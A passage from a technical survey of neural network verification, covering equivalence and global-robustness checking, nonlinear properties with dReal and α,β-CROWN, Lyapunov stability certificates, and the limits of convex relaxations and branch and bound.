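If the range is still too wide, ReluDiff splits the input box along the input that most strongly affects the difference between the networks. It doesn't choose by the effect on each network's output, because the input with the largest effect there may change both outputs in nearly the same way.

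Paulsen and colleagues ran the three tools on 842 equivalence properties of networks for ACAS Xu, handwritten digits and human activity recognition. ReluDiff proved 745, while neither of the other tools proved more than 413, and it was often ten to a hundred times faster. The other two are weaker than current verifiers because they don't tune their slopes by gradient ascent, but tuning would not have fixed the −0.5 in the example.

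NeuroDiff, a follow-up by the same group later in 2020, uses finer approximations. Both tools apply linear bound propagation to differences. Teuber and colleagues describe them as computing two linear functions of the input that enclose the difference at each layer.

### Checking a compressed classifier

VeryDiff, a newer tool by Teuber and colleagues, propagates three zonotopes together, one for each network and one for the difference between them. The networks must have the same number of layers, but the layers can differ in width because VeryDiff can pad the narrower one with zeros. To check ε-equivalence, it takes bounds from the difference zonotope and splits the input box if they are too wide.

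In tests of ε-equivalence, the median speedup was above 10 in eight of nine comparisons and 4.5 in the ninth. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times as fast as α,β-CROWN, which had to work on merged networks. Teuber and colleagues limit their claim to networks with similar weights, which makes sense because the term (W′ − W)y is small only if the weights are close.

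Bounding differences didn't help with Top-1 equivalence. To see why, let m be f's margin between two classes, its score for the first minus its score for the second. Suppose the verifier has shown that g's margin differs from m by at most 0.2. If f predicts the first class, m is at least 0, so g's margin is at least −0.2, and g might still predict the second. A tighter bound only narrows the range of inputs for which the networks might disagree. But if m is at least 0.6, g's margin is at least 0.4 and the networks must agree.

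Top-1 equivalence is also usually false on a large input set, because pruning almost always changes the answer for some inputs near a class boundary. Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a weaker property: whenever f is confident in its answer, g must give the same one. Classifiers commonly compute confidence with the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If the confidence in class i is at least p, with p between 0.5 and 1, then its score zᵢ satisfies

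zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(p/(1 − p)), for every other class j

For 90% confidence, this margin is ln 9, or about 2.2. If pruning never changes the margin between two scores by as much as 2.2, the networks agree wherever f is at least 90% confident. VeryDiff proved more than four times as many queries of this kind as α,β-CROWN. The guarantee depends on f having low confidence where it is likely to be wrong. If f is highly confident on nearly every input, the property is almost as hard to prove as Top-1 equivalence.

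Individual fairness probably has the same problem as Top-1 equivalence. If the protected attribute affects the score at all near the approval threshold, some pair of applicants will fall on opposite sides of it. A bound on the difference between two applicants' scores can prove fairness only for applicants whose scores are far enough from the threshold.

### What the copies can share

Roy et al. and Daggitt et al. both object that a merged file prevents a solver from sharing information between copies. How much such sharing helps depends on what the copies have in common.

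Neuron ranges are the easiest information to share. If two runs of one network cover the same input set, every hidden neuron has the same range in both, so the verifier has to compute it only once. This saves time but doesn't tighten the bound. In the monotonicity example, both ranges were already exact, and the bound was still −0.5. To get a tighter bound, the verifier also has to pair up corresponding neurons and track their differences. Pairing also works for a retrained network whose ranges aren't the same. If a neuron of f lies between 1 and 3 and differs from its counterpart in g by at most 0.1, the counterpart lies between 0.9 and 3.1.

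The `equal-to` and `isomorphic-to` declarations in VNN-LIB 2.0 identify which networks a solver can pair up. Roy and colleagues expect this to improve efficiency drastically. The results of ReluDiff and VeryDiff suggest that it will for solvers that then bound the differences between the paired networks.

### Splitting on differences

Global robustness compares one network on two inputs, whereas the methods so far compare two networks on one input. Both runs use the same weights, so any difference between them comes from the inputs. RaVeN (2024) bounds this difference layer by layer but doesn't split the problem into smaller cases, so its result is often inconclusive. SABRE, by Fukuda and colleagues, adds branch and bound to RaVeN.

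SABRE splits on the sign of a difference, whereas ordinary branch and bound splits on the sign of a single neuron's input. Suppose the difference Δ between a neuron's inputs in the two runs lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. The difference between the two ReLU outputs always lies between 0 and Δ. RaVeN encloses these possibilities with two lines:

l(u − Δ)/(u − l) ≤ ReLU difference ≤ u(Δ − l)/(u − l)

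At Δ = 0, the outputs must be equal, but the two lines still leave a gap. SABRE considers Δ ≤ 0 and Δ ≥ 0 separately. In each case the limits 0 and Δ are linear, so the gap closes. A linear programming solver bounds each case. SABRE picks the next neuron to split by estimating which split would improve the final bound most.

These splits can't always finish the proof. Consider

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

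which is just x. If the second input is larger than the first by d, with d between 0 and 0.1, the output also rises by d. The first ReLU rises by something between 0 and 0.1, and the second falls by something between 0 and 0.1, so the bounds on the total are 0 and 0.2. The true maximum is 0.1, because the two ReLUs never both change by the full amount. SABRE already knows the sign of both differences, so it has nothing left to split. Splitting on the individual neurons would give the exact answer. SABRE is therefore incomplete.

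Fukuda and colleagues tested it on 817 global robustness problems on five networks, with time limits from 7 minutes to 2 hours. They compared it with RaVeN and with two versions of branch and bound that split individual neurons. All the splitting methods run RaVeN first, so the last two columns count only the problems they solved that RaVeN did not. The column for individual neurons gives the better result of the two versions.

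| Network | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by splitting individual neurons | Added by SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 12 | 67 |
| Digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 27 | 54 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 8 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 31 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 24 | 33 |

SABRE raises the number of solved problems from 115 to 319, which is still only 39% of the total. The gain depends heavily on which neuron it chooses to split. SABRE solved 204 more problems with its own selection rule, but only 116 more when it split on differences at random.

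Splitting individual neurons worked better on the CIFAR-10 network, apparently because of the size of the differences. When the two inputs could differ by 1/256 per pixel, splitting individual neurons solved 16 additional problems and SABRE solved 5. At 3/256, SABRE solved 8 and individual splits solved 4. Fukuda and colleagues explain that splitting on a difference gains little when its range is already narrow, and that this network has many more unstable neurons than the others. They leave combining the two kinds of split for future work.

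For the image networks, the "global" robustness property covers only a small neighbourhood of one given image, because both inputs must lie within 2/256 to 12/256 of it. The ACAS Xu problems are closer to the definition of global robustness, since they use the operating ranges from the original benchmark.

### What SMT encodings offered

Relational properties are easy to state for an SMT solver, as Reluplex's two-copy encoding of global robustness showed. Both |x − x′| ≤ 0.1 and the limits on x′ are ordinary linear constraints, so the encoding needs no substitution and introduces no error at the edge of the domain. Equivalence is even simpler, because both networks can use the same input variables. Narodytska and colleagues checked equivalence this way with a SAT solver, which handles purely Boolean formulas. Their networks are binarized. All activations and nearly all weights are 1 or −1,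 so a Boolean formula can represent the networks exactly. Two networks are equivalent if no assignment satisfies both encodings with different labels.

These comparisons are difficult because a second copy of the network squares the number of combinations of active and inactive ReLUs to search, from 2ᵏ to 2²ᵏ. The problem stays in the same complexity class. Teuber and colleagues prove that Top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, like ordinary verification of a single network, and ε-equivalence was already known to be coNP-complete. But an exponential search over 600 ReLUs is far larger than one over 300, and Reluplex could verify global robustness only on small networks.

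An SMT solver could in principle avoid much of this search. If it first proved that each neuron in the first layer differs from its counterpart by at most 0.1, it could use this to bound the differences in the second layer and continue layer by layer, as ReluDiff does. But the standard procedure learns only from conflicts, and nothing directs it to compare a neuron with its counterpart.

Direct comparisons with SMT-based tools are rare. Paulsen and colleagues couldn't run Reluplex on the merged networks, and Fukuda and colleagues left out exact methods because they scale poorly. Teuber and colleagues included Marabou in their comparison, but the speedups they emphasise are over α,β-CROWN, which they regard as the state of the art. Athavale and colleagues had earlier used Marabou on merged copies of a classifier to check that it is robust wherever it is confident.

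The tools that bound differences are much less flexible than SMT solvers or merged models. ReluDiff takes two networks with the same structure, an input box and a number ε, and proves only that the outputs stay within ε of each other. VeryDiff checks three forms of equivalence, and SABRE checks global robustness. To verify a property that combines these, such as "the retrained network is monotone wherever the old one was confident", a user would have to extend one of the tools or use a merged model, which gives looser bounds.

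## What happened to nonlinear properties?

Networks that control physical systems often have nonlinear requirements. If a network outputs the two components of a force, y₁ and y₂, an engineer may want the total force to stay below 10:

y₁² + y₂² < 100

Reluplex and Planet accepted only linear constraints, so they couldn't be used to check nonlinear properties. Replacing them with bound propagation therefore didn't give up any support for such properties. Bound propagation should instead be compared with dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear formulas over the real numbers that Sicun Gao, Soonho Kong and Edmund Clarke presented in 2013.

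### dReal answers up to a tolerance

Exact answers about nonlinear formulas are hard to get. For polynomials, algorithms exist but can take extremely long. Once formulas may contain the sine function, no algorithm can decide them all. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, therefore change the question slightly. The user picks a small positive number δ and gives every variable a bounded range, and the solver returns one of two answers:

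- "unsat" means that the query has no solution.
- "δ-sat" means that the query has a solution if each of its conditions may be off by up to δ. The condition x = 0, for example, becomes |x| ≤ δ.

An "unsat" answer proves the property exactly. A "δ-sat" answer means only that the query has a solution once its conditions are loosened by δ, so the property may still be true. For example, x² > −0.0005 holds for every x in [−1, 1], so the query x² ≤ −0.0005 has no solution there. With δ = 0.001, the loosened condition is x² ≤ 0.0005, which x = 0 satisfies, so the solver may correctly return either "δ-sat" or "unsat". With δ = 0.0001, the loosened condition is x² ≤ −0.0004, which still has no solution, so the solver must return "unsat".

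Gao and colleagues argue that a "δ-sat" answer is useful even when the original query has no solution, because a system that becomes unsafe under a tiny perturbation is hardly safe in practice. This is convincing when the perturbed numbers are physical quantities, such as a distance to a wall, but less so when they are terms in a mathematical condition that has no slack by design.

The tolerance makes the problem decidable. The proof uses a grid over the variables' ranges, fine enough that no function in the formula changes by more than δ/4 between neighbouring points, and evaluates the formula at every grid point. This would be far too slow as an algorithm. For a function that changes up to ten times as fast as its input, δ = 0.001 requires 40,000 points per unit of length, or 1.6 billion in a unit square. dReal instead uses interval constraint propagation, which discards values that can't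 satisfy a constraint. If x² = y, with x in [0, 1] and y in [0.25, 4], then y can't exceed 1 and x can't be below 0.5. When the ranges stop shrinking, the solver splits one of them. Clipping in α,β-CROWN works in much the same way, but with linear functions of the inputs.

dReal's theory covers two kinds of statement that linear bound propagation doesn't handle. A formula may contain the solution of a differential equation, so a user can refer directly to where a trajectory will be after two seconds. Quantifiers may also alternate, as long as they range over bounded intervals, as *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (2012) shows. Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018), in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, turned part of this into practical algorithms for queries of the form "there is an x such that for every u …". The robot property from the discussion of quantifiers,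 which requires a safe action in every state, has exactly such a query as its negation.

### A relaxation for every operation

In a bound-propagation verifier, a nonlinear property becomes part of the computation graph, the network of elementary operations that the verifier bounds. For the force limit, the graph squares the two outputs, adds the squares and subtracts the sum from 100. The verifier must prove that the result is positive. The backward pass works as it does for ReLUs, provided every operation has linear lower and upper bounds.

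For a curve such as sine, these linear bounds depend on which way the curve bends. Between 0 and π it bends downward, so the line joining the curve's endpoints on an interval lies below it and a tangent lies above it. Between −π and 0 it bends upward, so the tangent lies below and the joining line above. If an interval includes parts of both regions, both bounds are tangents.

A product xy has two inputs, so its bounds are planes. Suppose that x lies between ℓₓ and uₓ, and y between ℓᵧ and uᵧ. Neither x − ℓₓ nor y − ℓᵧ can be negative, so their product can't be negative either. Multiplying out (x − ℓₓ)(y − ℓᵧ) ≥ 0 gives a lower bound on xy, and the other pairs of limits give the remaining bounds:

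xy ≥ ℓᵧx + ℓₓy − ℓₓℓᵧ

xy ≥ uᵧx + uₓy − uₓuᵧ

xy ≤ ℓᵧx + uₓy − uₓℓᵧ

xy ≤ uᵧx + ℓₓy − ℓₓuᵧ

These are the McCormick bounds. Any weighted average of the two lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, and the same holds for the upper bounds.

The bounds depend on how the user writes the property. Suppose x lies in [−1, 1] and the graph computes x² as the product x·x. The first McCormick lower bound becomes −2x − 1, which falls to −3 at x = 1. The second becomes 2x − 1, which falls to −3 at x = −1. Their average is −1 everywhere. The true minimum of x² is 0, but these bounds can't reach it because they treat the two factors as separate variables, whose product can be as low as −1.

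A dedicated square operation does better. Since (x − t)² is never negative,

x² ≥ 2tx − t², for any t

The line touches the curve at t. Setting t = 0 gives the exact minimum, 0. A verifier can tune t just as it tunes the slope α of a ReLU.

Splitting the interval at zero also fixes the lower bound on the product, since the McCormick lower bound is then 0 on each half. But with n variables, proving that x₁·x₁ + … + xₙ·xₙ is greater than −0.5 requires splitting every variable at zero. Ten variables produce 1,024 boxes, whereas a single pass is enough if the property is written with squares. VNN-LIB 2.0 has multiplication but no square operator, so a tool has to detect that both factors are the same variable.

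Li and colleagues list the operations that α,β-CROWN can relax, including division, powers, roots, exponentials, logarithms, sine, cosine, tangent and softmax. These are enough to express most formulas in an engineering textbook.

### Splitting on curved operations

A relaxation of a curve is never exact on an interval of positive length, so hard problems still need branch and bound. Splitting a ReLU at zero leaves two straight pieces, but splitting a sine leaves two shorter curves, and the verifier has to choose where to split. The midpoint is often a poor choice. For example, splitting a ReLU on [−1, 3] at the midpoint, 1, leaves the bend inside one of the pieces, while splitting at 0 makes both pieces straight.

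*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, which extends branching to any operation that has a relaxation. GenBaB is now part of α,β-CROWN. Before verification starts, it goes through many possible intervals for each type of operation. For each interval, it finds the cut that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines, and stores that cut in a table. This one-time step took between 49 seconds and about 13 minutes per network in the experiments.

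GenBaB also has to choose which neuron to split. It estimates the new bound for each candidate, because computing every one in full would take too long. GenBaB saves linear bounds that connect each neuron directly to the network's inputs, so each estimate recomputes only the operations right after the neuron and uses the saved bounds for the rest.

The table shows some of the results as numbers of properties proved. "Possible" counts the problems on which an attack found no counterexample. Shi and colleagues removed the easiest image problems beforehand, so the image results are weak evidence about typical images. GELU is a smooth activation function similar to ReLU.

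| Network | Possible | No branching | Branching on ReLUs only | Branching on all nonlinear operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, sine activations | 100 | 4 | has no ReLUs | 60 |
| Photographs, GELU activations | 100 | 44 | has no ReLUs | 82 |
| Photographs, small vision transformer | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| Power-grid planning | 22 | 16 | 21 | 22 |

Only the power-grid benchmark, ml4acopf, contains nonlinear properties. Its network outputs a plan for how much each power station should generate, and the properties require the plan to stay within physical limits, which are expressed with sines, products and squares. The other benchmarks in the table test local robustness, a linear property, on networks that compute curved functions.

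General branching helps most where there are no ReLUs to split. On the power-grid problems, it proved only one more than branching on ReLUs with the same selection rule, so the relaxations contributed more than general branching to proving nonlinear properties, at least on this small benchmark. The selection rule also mattered more than the choice of cut. On the sine network, midpoint cuts with an older selection rule proved 9 problems. The new rule raised this to 56, and optimised cuts added four more.

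Bounding curved operations correctly is hard for SMT-based tools too. Shi and colleagues compared their results with Marabou's published results on a network with sigmoid activations. Marabou's developers had reported proofs for 96 of 100 images, but an attack had found counterexamples for eight of the same 100 images, so at least four of the proofs appear to be wrong.

### Proving that a controller is stable

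Much of the work on nonlinear properties concerns stability. Suppose a controller moves a system from state x to state g(x) at each time step. The system should settle at a target state x\*, called the equilibrium. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system settles at x\*.

This is a claim about infinitely many steps, and a query about a network can describe only a fixed number of them. Lyapunov's method replaces it with a claim about one step. It uses a function V that is zero at x\*, positive everywhere else, and shrinks by at least a fixed fraction κ at each step:

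V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

With κ = 0.1, V falls to less than a tenth of its initial value within 22 steps. It keeps falling toward zero, so the state approaches x\*.

The argument works only if the condition also holds at the next state, and the one after that. The condition therefore has to hold on a set that the system never leaves, and a box usually isn't such a set. Take a system with two state variables that turns the state by 45 degrees around the origin and multiplies it by x₁² + x₂². Let

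V(x) = x₁² + x₂²

which is the squared distance from the origin. One step turns V into V³, so V shrinks if it starts below 1 and grows if it starts above 1. The region of attraction is the disc of radius 1.

On the box where both variables lie between −0.68 and 0.68, V is at most 0.925 and shrinks by more than 10% at every state except the origin. But the corner (0.68, 0.68) moves to about (0, 0.89), which is outside the box, so the condition on the box does not cover that state.

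A level set, the set of states where V(x) < ρ for some number ρ, doesn't have this problem, because V can't rise above ρ while V is decreasing. In the example, the condition V³ ≤ 0.9V holds wherever V is at most 0.948, so ρ = 0.9 works. The level set is a disc of radius 0.95, which covers 90% of the region of attraction.

A bound-propagation verifier needs a box. The older approach was to prove the condition on a whole box and then take the largest level set inside it. This fails on the box from −1 to 1 because V grows near the corners. It succeeds on the box from −0.68 to 0.68 but certifies only a disc of radius 0.68, about half the area of the other disc.

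Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, keep the larger box and make the condition apply only inside the level set. They start from the implication

for all x in B: if V(x) < ρ, then V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) lies in B

Written as an "or", this becomes

for all x in B: (V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) lies in B) or V(x) ≥ ρ

This disjunction is the earlier example of conjunctive normal form, and the verifier proves it as described there. To see why this is enough, take any state x in B with V(x) < ρ. The last condition is false there, so the bracketed part must be true. The next state therefore lies in B, and its V is at most (1 − κ)V(x), which is also below ρ. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

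In the example, with B from −1 to 1, the corner (1, 1) satisfies the disjunction because V is 2 there, which is above 0.9. Every state with V below 0.9 satisfies the bracketed condition.

Requiring g(x) to lie in B lets the certified region reach the sides of the box. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a system that multiplies the state by 0.9 at each step. With ρ above 2, the last condition never applies, and the proof covers the entire box from −1 to 1. The older approach would certify only the disc inside the box, which covers 79% of it.

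The difference grows with the number of state variables. A disc fills 79% of the square around it, but a six-dimensional ball fills only 8% of the box around it. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) describes the region of attraction as a vanishing part of the domain in high dimensions. The paper uses Zubov's theorem that the exact region of attraction is a level set of a suitable V. Level sets are therefore the natural shape for the condition. Loosening it to a box would add states that no controller was meant to handle, and it would add more of them as the dimension grows.

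Yang and colleagues also avoid having to verify that V is positive. They build V so that it can't be anything else, for example as

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x\*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x\*)‖₁

where φ is a neural network, R is a matrix of trained numbers, I is the identity matrix, and the bars with the subscript 1 add up the absolute values of the entries. The first term is never negative, and the second is positive everywhere except at x\*. To find the largest ρ that works, they try a value, move up or down depending on the result, and repeat. The decrease condition has no slack at the equilibrium itself, which causes a separate difficulty.

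### Bounds on derivatives

Many physical models describe a velocity f(x) instead of a next state. V must then decrease along the direction of motion:

∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ −κV(x)

where ∇V(x) is the vector of V's partial derivatives. For a system with velocities −x₁ + x₁x₂ and −x₂, and V = x₁² + x₂², the left side is

2x₁(−x₁ + x₁x₂) + 2x₂(−x₂) = −2x₁²(1 − x₂) − 2x₂²

Away from the origin, this is negative wherever x₂ is less than 1. When V is a neural network, α,β-CROWN adds operations to the graph that compute the derivative by the chain rule, as training software does, and then bounds them like any others.

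The continuous-time condition that Li and colleagues use excludes a small level set around the equilibrium, where V is below some number c₁. The verifier proves, for every x in the box,

∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ −κV(x) or V(x) > c₂ or V(x) < c₁

It must also prove that no trajectory leaves through a side of the box. On the side where x₁ is largest, for example, the velocity of x₁ must not be positive unless V is above c₂. Together, these conditions guarantee that every trajectory starting in the outer level set reaches the inner one in finite time and stays there. Proving that it then converges to the equilibrium requires a separate argument for the inner set.

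Barrier functions use derivatives to prove safety. A barrier function h is positive or zero at safe states and negative at unsafe ones. If its rate of change is at least −αh(x) at every safe state x, for some α > 0, then h can approach zero but never cross it.

When the controller isn't fixed yet, the property has an inner quantifier like the robot property's, because every safe state must have some control u that satisfies the condition. In many mechanical systems, though, the velocity depends linearly on u, so if the permitted controls form a polytope, one of its corners is always the best choice. If u lies between −1 and 1, for example, the verifier only has to evaluate the condition at −1 and 1 and take the larger result. Li and colleagues use this to rewrite the property exactly.

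### How the methods compare

Older tools for proving stability restrict the form of the system. Sum-of-squares methods prove that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, so every function involved must be a polynomial. Mixed-integer solvers need piecewise linear approximations of the system's physics. The SMT solver dReal accepts the original functions, but Yang and colleagues write that SMT-based work had produced only simple controllers. They attribute this to the complicated formulas produced by combining the controller, physics and Lyapunov function.

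Yang and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to certify larger regions than earlier methods had on several systems, but they also changed the condition to be proved, so one can't credit the verifier alone. They also report the first formal stability proofs for neural controllers that don't see the full state, on a pendulum and on a drone moving in a plane. These controllers rely on a second network, an observer, which estimates the state from measurements. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) explains that the verifier's input then consists of the true state and the estimation error. For a pendulum, the input is four numbers instead of two.

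How long a network takes to verify also depends on whether it was trained to make verification easier. Li and colleagues report that a drone controller trained with the verifier's bounds in the training objective was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

Some researchers use both kinds of tool. *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses dReal to check quadratic Lyapunov functions on CPUs and α,β-CROWN to check neural ones on a GPU. This split fits the view that dReal suits short formulas, though it isn't a direct comparison of the two tools.

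α,β-CROWN does badly on some stability problems. *Hyperlyve* (2026) compares it with a new method for Lyapunov functions that are ReLU networks, and found the new method faster on every problem. The new method verified an 80-neuron network in 1,519 seconds, while α,β-CROWN ran out of time without proving or disproving anything. Part of the trouble was that α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input, and the experiment had to leave out the origin, where the function isn't smooth. Each problem with p state variables therefore became 4p problems, presumably two boxes per variable for each of two conditions.

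Loose bounds were part of the problem. The derivative of a ReLU network jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off. In the simplest case, V(x) = |x| and the velocity is −x. For x in [−1, 1], the derivative of V is either −1 or 1, and the velocity lies between −1 and 1. The McCormick bounds allow their product to be as high as 1, although V never increases. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in a longer paper also called *Hyperlyve*, avoid this by first listing all the regions on which V is linear. Within each region the derivative is constant, so only the system's dynamics need bounding. V reaches its minimum on each region at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to prove that V is positive.

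The comparison needs caution because Yarbrough and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier version guaranteed correct results only in the limit of sufficiently dense sampling, so α,β-CROWN had to prove something stronger. The longer paper removes this limitation and still reports speedups of at least ten times over branch-and-bound verifiers. However, its theory assumes smooth dynamics, which a ReLU controller would usually violate. Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking a piecewise linear Lyapunov function is coNP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast on every problem.

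They demonstrate their method on the system with velocities −x₁ + x₁x₂ and −x₂, which is known to have no polynomial Lyapunov function on the whole plane, so a sum-of-squares search for one there must fail. Near the origin, x₁² + x₂² works, as the calculation above shows. An eight-neuron candidate for V divided the larger box from −10 to 10 into 16 regions and failed in ten of them. The method returns such failures as counterexamples for further training.

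### What is still outside

A verifier can't bound an operation until someone writes a relaxation for it. Li and colleagues list no operation comparable to dReal's solutions of differential equations. A user can approximate the equation with small time steps, but then the proof covers only the approximation unless someone also bounds its error. The output must also consist of ordinary numbers, but some stability conditions require a matrix to be positive definite, a property that involves all its entries at once. Li and colleagues had to find a different condition that compares two numbers.

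Verifiers' input languages exclude more nonlinear properties than linear bound propagation does. Daggitt and colleagues point out that few verifiers accept the products of variables that VNN-LIB 2.0 allows. A user of α,β-CROWN can avoid the format by writing the nonlinear part in PyTorch or by using an interface that copies dReal's. In the simplest case, a user with a dReal script can change one import line and submit a condition such as sin(x) + cos(y) = z with a tolerance of 0.001.

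Probabilistic properties need a different formulation. "The controller recovers from 99% of gusts" isn't a statement about every input, so no single bound can prove it. Li and colleagues treat disturbances as extra inputs that may take any value within given limits. If this succeeds, it proves the property for every disturbance within those limits, which is stronger than a probabilistic guarantee. Branch and bound could also prove the 99% statement if all gusts in a box are equally likely and the verifier has proved recovery on pieces that make up 99% of the box's volume.

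To prove a property over unbounded time, the user has to supply the Lyapunov or barrier function. If the verifier rejects it, the system may still be stable, and a different function might prove that it is. Without such a function, a verifier can follow the system for a fixed number of steps by computing a box around all possible next states, then a box around the states after that. Each box includes some states that the system can't reach, and these errors can build up with each step.

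## Which properties can be stated but not proved?

A verifier can accept a query about a true property, then reach its time limit and report "unknown" because its lower bound never rose above zero. This can happen when the relaxation is too loose, the search has too many cases, the property holds with no margin, or the margin is smaller than the computer's rounding errors. The user can't tell from "unknown" which of these applies, or whether the property is true.

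### How tight can a single pass be?

Linear programming requires convex regions, which contain the line segment between any two of their points. If the input z of a ReLU ranges from l to u, with l < 0 < u, the smallest convex region around the ReLU's graph is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). No convex relaxation based only on a single neuron's input and output can be tighter. Planet's linear program uses this triangle for every neuron.

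Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that all the verifiers they knew of that relax the problem to a linear program fit into one framework. They then computed the best bound the framework allows, which took more than 22 CPU-years. For a given image, an attack gives an upper bound on the size of change the network can tolerate, and a verifier gives a lower bound. On networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR photographs, the framework's best bound didn't significantly narrow the gap between the two, so better optimisation alone was unlikely to help much.

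A network with two neurons shows what the triangles miss. Take

y₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), for x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1]

and the property y₁ + y₂ < 2.5. It is true, because the sum never exceeds 2. Each neuron's input ranges from −2 to 2, so the upper sides of the triangles are

y₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and y₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2

These add up to x₁ + 2, which reaches 3. For example, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the triangles allow both neurons to output 1.5, although each actually outputs 1.

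Constraining several neurons together can overcome this limit. In this example, y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 holds at every input, and adding it to the linear program proves the property.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the limit while still relaxing one neuron at a time. It treats the neuron as a function of all the values that feed into it, where the triangle uses only their weighted sum. In the example, this gives

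y₁ ≤ x₂ + 1 and y₂ ≤ 1 − x₂

and these two bounds add up to exactly 2. (The first neuron also satisfies y₁ ≤ x₁ + 1, and the upper side of its triangle is just the average of its two new bounds.) A neuron with many inputs has exponentially many such inequalities, so a verifier has to search for the useful ones. The paper reports that its fast propagation algorithm proved more than the strongest possible algorithm restricted to triangles.

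VNN-COMP 2026 shows roughly what a single pass achieves today. One entrant, SuperSimple, was a deliberately minimal baseline that runs an attack, then CROWN, then CROWN with tuned slopes, and never splits. Ladner and colleagues report that on the regular track it found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, compared with 1,182 and 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. So the attack found most of the violations, but a single pass gave only about a quarter of the proofs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to single passes, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and several benchmarks leave out images that plain CROWN can verify. On two of those benchmarks, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, SuperSimple proved nothing, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 and 139 properties. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN did.

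### Too many cases

Splitting proves the two-neuron property in three cases. If the first neuron is off, the sum is at most 2. If it is on, the verifier must also split the second neuron, and the sum is at most 2 in both resulting cases.

Suppose there are 40 such pairs, each with its own two inputs, and the property is that their 80 outputs add up to less than 100. The true maximum is 80, but the triangles give an upper bound of 120. Each pair that the verifier splits completely lowers the bound by 1, so it has to split 21 pairs to get below 100. With three cases per pair, that makes 3²¹ cases, or about 10 billion, even though the true maximum is 20 below the limit. A person would bound each pair separately, but the neurons in a trained network don't fall into independent pairs.

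The constraint y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2, written once for each pair, proves the large property without any splitting. This constraint is a cutting plane, because every real input satisfies it but it cuts off part of the relaxation. α,β-CROWN can add cutting planes to its linear bounds. Its BICCOS component infers them from cases that branch and bound has already closed. For instance, if the search has ruled out every counterexample in which neurons A and B are both active, the verifier can require at least one of them to be inactive in the remaining cases. SMT solvers similarly learn clauses from conflicts.

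The number of cases depends on how the network computes its function as well as on the function itself. ReluSplitter, a program that generates benchmarks, rewrites a network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify. It does this by making stable neurons unstable. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between 1 and 3, so the neuron always outputs z. It can be replaced by

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

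which also equals z, but both new neurons are unstable, and at z = 2 a single pass now gives a bound that is 0.5 too low, whatever slope it uses. On the 120 ReluSplitter problems in the competition, which include some original networks, α,β-CROWN still solved everything. NeuralSAT solved 108, PyRAT 94 and SuperSimple 52.

Even the simplest kind of property can have too many cases to check in the time allowed. For another benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method meant to make robustness easier to certify. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 local robustness properties, with up to 1,000 seconds for each. The verifier timed out on 2,994, or 5%. Widening one of the CIFAR-10 networks raised the timeout rate on it from 6.6% to 14.3%.

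On the other hand, a problem that is hard in the worst case may be manageable at the sizes people test. The SAT ReLU benchmark encodes random logic formulas with up to 100 Boolean variables as small networks, half of them satisfiable and half not. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and two other tools solved all 100 problems. PyRAT proved 39 of the 50 unsatisfiable ones, and NNV and n2v proved none. (α,β-CROWN also uses mixed-integer programming on small networks, so its bounds may not deserve all the credit.)

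### When the margin is zero

Some true properties leave no room for error in the bound. Take

x·x ≥ 0, for x in [−1, 2]

and suppose the verifier relaxes x·x as a product of two variables, using the McCormick bounds. On a box from l to u with 0 inside it, the best lower bound it can get is l·u, the smallest product of two numbers that range over the box independently. On the original box this is −2, so the verifier halves the box. In the half without 0, the bound is positive. The other half needs another split, and so on:

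| Halvings | Box that contains 0 | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−1, 2] | −2 |
| 1 | [−1, 0.5] | −0.5 |
| 2 | [−0.25, 0.5] | −0.125 |
| 3 | [−0.25, 0.125] | −0.03125 |

After k halvings the bound is −2/4ᵏ, which approaches 0 but never reaches it. The point 0 lies one third of the way along the original box, and one third or two thirds of the way along every later box that contains it, so a cut in the middle never falls on 0.

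The earlier fixes are harder to apply when the expression contains a trained network, because a cut at 0 requires knowing where the expression touches zero, and a dedicated square operation requires recognising the expression's form.

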